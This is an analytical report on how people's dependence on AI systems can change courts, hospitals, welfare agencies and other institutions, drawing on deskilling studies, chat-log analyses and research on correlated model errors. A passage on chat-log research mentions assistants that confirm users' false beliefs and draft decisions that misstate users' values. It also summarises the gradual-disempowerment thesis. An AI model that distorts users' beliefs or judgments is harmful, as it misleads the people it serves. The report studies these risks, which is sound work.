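# How individual dependence on AI adds up to institutional change

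## Individual dependence, institutions and the step between them

AI dependence is a person's inability or unwillingness to do a task acceptably without an artificial intelligence (AI) system that they have come to use for it. A lawyer may become unable to draft a brief without a chatbot, and a caseworker may refuse to decide a benefit claim until software has scored it. Lawyers and caseworkers do much of the work of courts and welfare agencies, so when enough of them become dependent, the institutions sometimes change too. Concluding that a particular court, agency or university will change also requires showing how what many people do there changes the institution. This step is easy to leave out, and it is usually the hardest part of the assessment.

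### Dependence, delegation and autonomy

Suppose that two teachers use the same AI system to write end-of-term reports on their pupils, and the system goes down for a week when the reports are due. The first teacher gives up her weekend and writes thirty reports that parents cannot tell from last year's. The second, who has not written a report himself in three years, manages only a stock phrase for each child and tells the head that the reports will be late. Only the second teacher is dependent on the system, and nobody could have seen this while it was running. He would also count as dependent if he were able to write the reports but refused, because the parents would be left without them either way.

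*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, applies much the same test to organisations, namely whether people can take the work back in practice. An organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still have no workable alternative to it.

Dependence also differs from a mistake in using AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance, a failure of judgment in a single instance, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system stand in for one's own judgment and learning. Each can occur without the other. A programmer who accepts one piece of insecure code has over-relied once but may be able to write the program herself. The second teacher may have caught every error in every draft and still depend on the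 system.

Dependence may or may not lead to a loss of autonomy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, from their own motivations and without external control. For assessing institutions, it is more useful to define loss of autonomy narrowly, as a decline in a person's capacity to judge and act on their own values and an accurate view of the facts. If the second teacher still knows his pupils and rewrites any draft that describes a child inaccurately, he has lost little more than a writing skill. He has also lost some autonomy if he has stopped forming a view of the children and signs whatever the system produces.

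Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, illustrate this distinction with navigation. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite positioning has lost a skill without becoming any less able to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues also consider deferring to another's judgment harmless in itself. Their concept of situational disempowerment covers people whose beliefs are inaccurate, whose value judgments are not really theirs, or whose actions do not fit their values. It concerns outcomes, so it can apply to someone whose capacities are intact. For example, a resident who wants to save a forest but is short of time might let an AI system draft a public comment that misstates her position. She is disempowered on that occasion, even though she could have written the comment herself. Capacity is the better thing to track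 here because an institution outlasts any one occasion. Capacity and situational disempowerment are still connected, however. Sharma and colleagues argue that episodes of disempowerment compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect the distortion.

Ibrahim and colleagues grant that it matters little if calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They think language models are different because the models are not reliably correct across the areas where people use them, and because the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning and writing, support many others. Only the first reason weakens as the models improve.

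### What an institution is

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and practices that organises what people do. Definitions vary less than they once did, and *Formal and informal institutions* describes a near-consensus that institutions are systems of socially embedded rules and norms. Hodgson (2006) uses a definition of this kind in *What Are Institutions?*, and counts language, money and table manners as institutions along with law and firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* mainly covers organisations and systems of organisations, which are more complex than a single convention and less complete than a society. The wider definition suits this report better because it includes peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication and which belongs to no single organisation.

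The encyclopedia entry adds an account of how the roles in an institution depend on one another. A person in one role often cannot do their task until someone in another role has done theirs. For example, a judge cannot rule on evidence that no one has gathered. So a person's loss of skill can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on who has to use their work.

Hodgson argues that an institution is more than the behaviour that goes on in it, since the British monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep. An institution also differs from its written rules, because a law that everyone ignores is only a proclamation. An assessor should therefore look for a change in the rules, roles and practices that people actually follow, or in what those rules bring about. Institutional change cannot be inferred from a survey of habits or from the rule book.

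It also helps to say which of an institution's functions is in question. A court, for example, settles disputes, establishes facts and gives the losing side reasons. If judges relied on AI to write their opinions, they might settle disputes as before while the written reasons explained less and less of how they had decided. Whether the court had changed would then depend on which function was meant.

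### Coleman's diagram

In 1986, the American sociologist James Coleman introduced a diagram of the relation between individuals and society, which he used again in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). The diagram is shaped like a boat, with two social facts at the ends of the deck and two facts about individuals on the keel below. A claim such as "cheap AI weakens the courts" links the two social facts directly, along the deck. Coleman wanted explanations to go through individuals instead, showing how conditions shape individuals, how individuals act, and how their actions combine into a new social fact. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, attaches a question to each of these three links. The table shows the questions alongside Coleman's own example (Max Weber's thesis on Protestantism and capitalism) and an invented case about lawyers.

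| Link | Question | Weber's thesis | Lawyers who depend on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions shape individuals | How does the social condition affect people? | Protestant doctrine gives believers certain values | Heavy caseloads and cheap AI leave young lawyers with little practice in legal research |
| Individuals act | How does their behaviour change? | People with those values approach economic life differently | They file briefs that they cannot fully check |
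| Actions combine | How does the changed behaviour produce a new social fact? | The new conduct helps to bring about a capitalist economy | Open |

Sociologists also call these links the situational, action-formation and transformation mechanisms. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a study of social simulation with language models, uses these names.

The last cell stays open because testing the lawyers, even every lawyer in the country, wouldn't show what belongs in it. Their weak briefs may lead judges to decide more cases wrongly, opposing counsel may catch the errors at some cost to their clients, or the court may start to fine offenders and the problem may shrink to a nuisance. Which of these happens depends on how the court handles a brief once it arrives. Coleman complained that Weber had skipped this link, writing that Weber's analysis was "almost totally silent" on the combined effect of many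 people's economic conduct.

Aggregation is the process by which many individual changes produce a change in an institution. According to Ylikoski, Coleman's key message is that a social fact is a simple sum of individual facts only in exceptional cases. A referendum comes close, since its result is a count of votes. Most institutions work differently. Suppose twenty caseworkers in an office draft refusals and one senior officer reads every draft before it goes out. If all twenty caseworkers lose the ability to spot an unsound refusal and the senior officer keeps it, the letters may be as sound as before, though she will be much busier. If only she loses it, bad refusals that she used to stop will reach claimants. Her loss does more damage than the caseworkers' twenty because she is the last person to check each letter.

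People also respond to one another. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, households that are unhappy with their surroundings move, and each move changes both the neighbourhood they leave and the one they join, so that some contented neighbours become unhappy and move too. The result can be a sharply segregated city even though no household wanted segregation, so a city's segregation doesn't prove that its residents favour it. Ylikoski draws a similar lesson from Mark Granovetter's threshold models, in which each person joins a collective action once enough others have. The average attitude in a group can be a very poor guide to what the group ends up doing. Two professions whose members are on average equally ready to hand work to AI might therefore end up handing over very different amounts.

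If "the profession has become dependent on AI" means only that most of its members are dependent, the statement counts individuals and does not describe the institution. Ylikoski notes a similar problem in the Weber example, where a community's adoption of Protestantism partly consists in its members' adopting new values and so cannot simply be the cause of them. The same caution applies at the other end of the diagram, where a change in an institution has to be something more than the number of people who have changed.

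### Dependent people, unchanged institution, and the reverse

Suppose nobody in a country can fill in a tax return without an AI system any more. If the returns still arrive on time and are as accurate as before, the tax office can assess, collect and audit as it always has. The taxpayers' dependence makes the country more vulnerable to a failure of the AI system, which may one day matter a great deal, but it doesn't change tax collection unless the system fails.

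Experiments on markets support the general point. Hodgson cites Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), who found that markets of "zero intelligence" artificial traders behaved much like markets of human traders. Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that buyers who act from habit generate the same downward-sloping demand curve as buyers who calculate. In both cases a hard budget limit largely determines the outcome, because it leaves traders few alternatives however they think. Hodgson calls such institutions agent insensitive, but he warns against treating them as the normal case, because most constraints are softer than a budget and leave people some choice. It seems to follow that dependence should worry an assessor most where officials and professionals have discretion over how a rule applies to a case. Sentencing and refereeing a paper leave far more discretion than an auction does.

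Institutions can also change without their members losing anything, so we can't assume from a changed institution that its members have lost something. Ylikoski retells a case that Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied, the rankings of American law schools by the magazine *US News*. Applicants used the rankings because they made schools easy to compare. Most deans thought the rankings were badly done and harmful, but they couldn't ignore what applicants were reading, so they changed the work of their admissions and careers staff to suit the rankings. Employers could then start to treat a school's rank as information about its graduates, which made rank more valuable to students and increased the pressure on deans. In time the schools changed whom they admitted, how they spent their money and what they taught, and they grew more alike. Nobody became less able to do anything, and applicants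 were arguably better informed, or at least felt so.

To fit such cases into the diagram, Ylikoski adds an arrow from people's actions back to other people's beliefs and opportunities, so the process can repeat several times before a new social fact appears. The arrow is useful for AI because one group's use of a system can force a response from another group that never wanted it. An institution can also change without this loop. When a hospital board buys an AI system to sort emergency patients, admissions change almost immediately, before any nurse has had time to forget how to sort patients unaided.

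### Where the question came from

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. This thesis, gradual disempowerment, concerns whole economies, cultures and states. Studies of AI users have looked at individuals, and sometimes only at single conversations. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues, for example, to individual transcripts from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They offer a reasonable conjecture about how individual use connects to these larger changes, though single transcripts cannot test it. Teams of people and AI whose output no longer expresses the people's values might still outcompete people working alone, and important work would then move away from human values.

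Other writers mostly assert the link. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that individual choices to rely on AI "collectively create a dependency spiral". Krook states as an assumption that once machines make important decisions, institutional powers will come to prefer them to human decision-makers. Ibrahim and colleagues list both doctors' fading diagnostic skill and hospital departments' reduced human oversight as long-term effects, without deriving one from the other. Jedlička (2026) criticises this gap from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He wants them to specify mechanisms, including how people organise and resist. He offers his own historical cases only as analogies, but his demand is fair,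 and it applies to a single court or university as much as to civilisation.

### The questions to ask

An assessor can meet that demand by asking seven questions in order about one institution at a time. The order saves work because the assessor can stop if the people who carry out a function don't depend on AI, or if no path leads from their dependence to the institution. In either case, something else has changed the institution, and the remaining questions belong to a different inquiry.

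1. Which institution is it, and which of its functions?
2. How dependent on AI are the people who carry out that function?
3. By what path does their dependence add up to a change in the institution?
4. Who gains power?
5. What kind of institutional change results?
6. Can anyone undo it?
7. What else could explain it?

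## Measuring how far individuals have lost autonomy

An assessor can measure four aspects of how much a court's clerks or a hospital's doctors depend on AI: how often they use it, how often they accept its wrong advice, how well they work without it, and how much they leave moral judgments to it. The same person can look dependent on one measure and independent on another, so it matters which measure a claim about dependence uses.

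Frequency of use is the easiest measure to collect, because software logs it, but it is probably the least useful. The two teachers' logs for their end-of-term reports would have looked alike until the system went down. Frequency also doesn't show what people use the system for. A judge who asks it fifty times a day what an abbreviation means has given up less autonomy than one who asks it once a week how to rule.

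Measuring how often people accept wrong advice takes more work, because the assessor has to plant the errors. Suppose a caseworker reviews fifty old benefit claims with AI recommendations, ten of which are deliberately wrong, and she accepts eight of the wrong ones. To interpret this, we need to know how she would have decided those ten claims alone. If she would have got only two right, the advice has made no difference and she may never have had the skill. If she would have got nine right, she has the skill but isn't using it, so she would do badly on this measure but well in an outage. The assessor also has to check how she treats the forty sound recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch all ten errors.

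How well people perform without the AI is the measure closest to the definition of AI dependence. Someone who does badly may have lost a skill or never learned it, so the measure needs a comparison, either with the same people's work before they had the AI or with similar people who never had it. Even a large drop in performance doesn't establish a loss of autonomy. The largest body of evidence on whether people still form their own views comes from chat logs.

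### Beliefs and value judgments in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests. A more capable model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, for instance because the assistant confirms a theory that the user's family is spying on him.
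- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant drafted it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all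 use, so an assessor who focused on the most common use would have missed the conversations where these cases were more frequent.

These figures cover conversations that could mislead someone, but most transcripts don't show whether anyone was misled. For example, a user who asks whether to leave her husband may ignore the answer. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret over a message already sent. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may not return to the chat to say so.

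The study covers only single conversations, so it cannot distinguish somebody who asks for a verdict on one quarrel from somebody who has asked for one every day for a year. The data therefore cannot show whether anyone's capacity to judge has declined. The study's separate rating for "reliance and dependency" seems closer to what an assessor needs, since its severe level describes a user who cannot function without AI. But that rating is based on what people write about themselves in a single chat, and the study did not test how they managed without AI.

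Claude.ai keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They don't know why, though the timing roughly matches the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took months. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. The people who leave ratings may have changed as well. If better models make fewer basic errors for users to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample even if nobody behaves differently. The rise is therefore weak evidence that people in general were handing over more of their judgment.

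Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for loss of autonomy, across all three kinds. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. If an institution surveys its staff about whether they like an AI system, those who have lost the most autonomy may give the most favorable answers.

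Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment, and give the example of steering by the stars. A traveller who can't do that still knows where he is if he has satellite positioning, but a doctor who can no longer spot a growth on a screen has lost part of her view of the facts. The same distinction should be applied to experiments on lost skill.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

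In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it, because a trial at the centres switched the system on or off according to the date. The study compares 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after.

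The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any skill they lost was an established one.

It is less clear whether the AI caused the fall, because the study only compares one period with another. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors who were tired or rushed might have missed more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas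 per examination hardly changed, but these growths were too rare for the comparison to support a firm conclusion.

Two other studies found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed a single centre from 2021 to 2023 and found that the detection rate in examinations without AI held steady. But doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss.

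Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) make that objection in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and their own Norwegian trial had a clearer design. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors' share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of this rise disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations.

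Pedersen and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is a better guide to what would happen in an outage, when doctors are still used to the AI, and the Norwegian trial to what would happen if a hospital withdrew the system for good.

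The Norwegian result may be less reassuring than it appears. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it and removing it made no difference to them. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. The confidence interval for the experienced group is consistent with a true rate of about 23% to 31% after removal, and the low end is close to the Polish figure. It seems best to treat deskilling among experienced doctors as an open question, and to test the doctors at the hospital being assessed instead of using the Polish figure.

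### Learners who had AI help

Experiments on learners can assign AI use at random, which rules out most rival explanations. But a learner who does badly may never have acquired the skill, so these experiments don't test whether experienced doctors lose skills they already have.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with paid online participants in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the experiments and answered reading comprehension questions in the third. One group had a GPT-5-based assistant that could give them the answer to every problem. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so the share they skipped measures how readily they gave up.

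Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers and gave them two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The table shows the results of all four experiments. The programmers' average scores come from Anthropic's summary of the study, *AI assistance coding skills*. The last column gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

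| Experiment | People analysed | Unaided score, no earlier AI | Unaided score after AI help | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest | 585 | 77% | 71% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 67% | 50% | 0.74 |

The top row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to make sure that everyone could do basic fractions, but participants with the AI assistant could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 with AI, which left an unusually able comparison group. Liu and colleagues corrected for this in their next experiment by using a pretest without AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to six,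 and the smaller figure is more reliable.

The evidence on giving up is more mixed. In the initial fractions experiment, people who had used AI later skipped 20% of problems, against 11% for the others. With the pretest added, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the reading experiment they were 8% and 1%, a difference less likely to be chance.

All of these sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the final problems came straight afterwards. The people without AI had just had more practice, which alone might explain why they did better. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. They cite a longer classroom study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. So the finding isn't confined to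 brief online sessions, but the table is no basis for predicting how ten years of AI use would affect a lawyer.

Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). This matters for institutions because people need that skill to check an AI system's work. The programmers with AI also weren't significantly faster on average, so in this case no clear gain in speed offset the loss of skill.

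In one of their pilot studies, 35% of the people the researchers had told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, and the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer who gives staff an unsupervised test may therefore measure the AI's ability instead of theirs.

How people used the AI mattered at least as much as whether they had it. In Liu and colleagues' pretest experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split among the programmers they could classify. Half had relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and these groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. The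 other half had asked for explanations or concepts, sometimes along with code, and averaged 65% or more.

So far there is better evidence that some ways of using AI preserve skill than that any of them helps people learn more than they would have alone. Two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. But two people can't establish much, and because all the participants chose how to use the assistant, the more diligent may have learned more anyway. Pedersen and colleagues report that doctors in the Okumura study who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after the AI arrived, but that study had no comparison group without AI to show what caused the improvement.

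### From test results to capacity in an outage

A drop in individual scores becomes useful to an institution once somebody turns it into work that would or would not get done. Suppose a benefits office has 40 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a day correctly with an AI system. The office switches the system off for a day without warning. Sixteen caseworkers still decide 14 claims each, which was everyone's average before the office bought the system. The other 24 manage only six each. The office's capacity without the AI is then

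(16 × 14) + (24 × 6) = 368 claims a day,

or 46% of its usual 800.

Dependence accounts for less than half of the shortfall. If everyone had kept their skills, the office would still decide only 560 claims a day, because work by hand is slower. Losing the tool therefore explains 240 of the 432 claims in the shortfall, and lost skill explains the other 192. More generally, if a share *s* of the staff is dependent and their unaided output has fallen by a fraction *f*, the office keeps 1 − *s* × *f* of its original unaided capacity. Here *s* is 0.6 and *f* is 8/14, or about 0.57, so the office keeps about 66%.

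This formula requires the drop among dependent people only, so it is easy to misuse published results in it. The fall in Poland from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of 21%, is an average over all 19 doctors, including any who lost nothing. Multiplying it by the share of dependent staff would count the unaffected doctors twice and make the hospital look safer than it is.

The share of dependent staff is worth measuring carefully because it affects how many claims the office could decide during an outage. The office could decide 368 claims a day if 60% of staff were dependent, compared with 432 at 40% and 304 at 80%. A five-day outage at 368 claims a day would leave a backlog of 2,160, which would take 27 working days to clear if the office could decide 80 extra claims a day afterwards.

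Adding up the caseworkers' output also assumes that each caseworker can finish a claim alone. If two senior officers must approve every decision and can check only 250 a day without the AI, the office can issue no more than 250 a day, however many the caseworkers make. The office should therefore test the senior officers first.

These calculations don't measure autonomy, because a caseworker who decides 14 claims on the test day may sign whatever the system recommends on every other day. To check for this, the office could have staff write down their own decision and reasons on a sample of claims before they see the recommendation, and then count how often they change a sound decision to an unsound one.

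### What keeps skills alive

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now", though some approaches look promising. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of the AI tutor designed to support learning avoided part of the harm in the study by Bastani and colleagues. This is better evidence than the comparison between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, because the pupils didn't choose their version. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people delegated less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback on their own thinking. Delegating less should help people keep their skills, but it doesn't by itself show that they kept them.

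Airlines have faced this problem for longer, since autopilots handle most of a typical flight. United States rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, all of which can be in a simulator. In 2013 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, also urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors.

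There is less evidence that such practice works than its long history might suggest. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study didn't compare pilots who had to practise with pilots who didn't, so it can't show whether the rules help. But it does suggest that a rule about landings protects the skill that lasts best anyway. A benefits office would probably gain little from making caseworkers type their letters by hand, and more from having them decide some claims every week without the AI.

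## How separate decisions to rely on AI combine

The benefits office's total lost output was roughly the sum of the output each caseworker lost, because caseworkers finish claims alone. Separate decisions to rely on AI can also change an institution when nobody's output falls. People may begin to make the same errors, one person's use of AI may prompt a colleague to start using it, and organisations that use AI may take work from those that don't. Each process leaves different evidence, so an assessor can often tell which one is happening. The figures in the worked examples below are invented unless the text names a source.

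### Errors that coincide

Correlated reliance means that many people rely on the same or similar AI systems, so that their errors and choices coincide. If *n* people each make a judgment with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the variance of their average is

σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as more people join in, so the variance can't fall below *r*σ², however many people the institution employs.

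Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide one claim a day and are wrong 10% of the time. The variance of a single right-or-wrong decision is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agency makes an average of 100 wrong decisions a day whatever the correlation *r* between caseworkers' errors, but the spread around that average depends heavily on *r*.

| Correlation between caseworkers' errors (*r*) | Standard deviation of the daily error rate | Number of independent caseworkers with the same spread |
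|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 21 points | 2 |
| 1 | 30 points | 1 |

Error rates can't be negative, so a standard deviation of 21 points around an average of 10% is a poor fit for a bell curve. It could arise if every caseworker follows the same AI advice on half of all days and decides alone on the rest. The advice is wrong for everyone on one in ten of the days they follow it, perhaps because the system misreads a rule that took effect overnight, so the agency gets every case wrong one day in twenty.

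Suppose the agency's appeals staff can correct 150 decisions a day. If the caseworkers err independently, the staff can nearly always keep up, because the number of errors rarely exceeds 130. If the errors are correlated, a bad day produces 1,000 wrong decisions, which take the staff about a week to correct. Caseworkers make no more errors on average than before, but the appeals system no longer corrects them promptly.

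The value of *r* depends on how closely people follow the system. If each caseworker follows the same system on a share *c* of claims, whether or not its advice is sound, and is as accurate as the system when deciding alone, then *r* equals *c*². Following it on 71% of claims gives an *r* of about 0.5. *r* is lower when people spot and reject wrong advice, so the planted-error test described earlier is useful here too.

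The formal theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, starts with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Earlier writers had compared the practice to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own human judgment or use a more accurate algorithmic ranking, which is identical for both firms. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

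Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but leaves the two firms worse off. Each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people overall if both relied on human judgment. This isn't true of every more accurate algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would give both firms nearly the best candidates available.

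The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture in such a market does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Buying from different AI companies helps an agency's offices avoid correlated errors only if the companies' systems fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and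 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random picking predicts. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Later measurements are consistent with this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models from nine families and found that the correlation needed for the variance formula averaged 0.46 on a mixture of subjects and 0.38 on a harder set. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

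If any two of the agency's caseworkers used different systems, with a correlation of 0.46 between systems, and each still followed the advice on 71% of claims, *r* would be about 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23. The standard deviation of the daily error rate would fall from 21 points to 14, still far above 0.9. Even this estimate may understate how bad the worst days would be. Chen also gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 families, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. That figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

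Models share some errors because certain cases are hard, which has little to do with AI companies copying one another. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) finds that hard cases accounted for most of the shared errors in its tests, and mixing models doesn't make those cases easier. Mistakes in a test's answer key could also make models look alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models, whose errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 on robust measures. Removing the questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

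People's errors correlate even without AI, because some cases are hard for everyone and caseworkers who took the same training course will share some misconceptions. The assessor therefore needs to know how much *r* has risen since people began to use AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers a rough comparison from forecasting. The errors of three older models from different companies correlated at 0.77 on 568 questions, whereas the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

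Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and found none distinguishable from ordinary movement towards the truth. This is only weakly reassuring, because the study compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. It also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. There is good evidence that AI systems share errors, but much less evidence that those errors have spread to the people who use them.

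An assessor could test for correlated reliance in a particular agency by giving staff in several offices the same fifty old claims and counting how often two people who both get a claim wrong make the same mistake. The clearest sign is a rise in that count compared with similar decisions from before the agency bought the AI, if it has them. The assessor could also check how much the daily error rate varies. For 1,000 caseworkers with an average error rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 6 percentage points implies an *r* of about 0.04, although an unusually difficult batch of claims can also increase the variation.

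### One global system or several local ones

Errors can also become shared through what an AI system learns from. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a population in which each person starts with one noisy observation of some fact. People then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. An AI system, which the model calls an aggregator, collects these beliefs and feeds a summary back. Its output *a* changes according to

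*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ)*m*(*t*),

where *m* is a weighted average of what people currently believe and ρ is the weight on the system's own previous output. A low ρ means that the system updates quickly. Each person then gives some weight to the system's output and the rest to other people, so the system is soon learning from beliefs that it helped to form.

In the model, everyone eventually settles on the same belief. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far it lies from the plain average of the original observations, which is the best estimate the population could make. The two can differ even without AI. Suppose two thirds of doctors work in cities, and any two doctors from the same kind of place are five times as likely to talk as a city doctor and a rural one. By the model's formulas, city doctors' observations then get about 76% of the weight in the shared belief instead of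 67%. AI makes this imbalance worse if both groups rely on it equally and city doctors account for more than 80% of its training weight.

One way to try to correct the imbalance is to give rural doctors more weight in training. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can work reliably only when updating is slow. In that case, a range of training weights improves on having no AI across many levels of segregation and reliance. Once updating is fast enough, essentially no choice of weights does so, because the system feeds the population's current distortions back to it.

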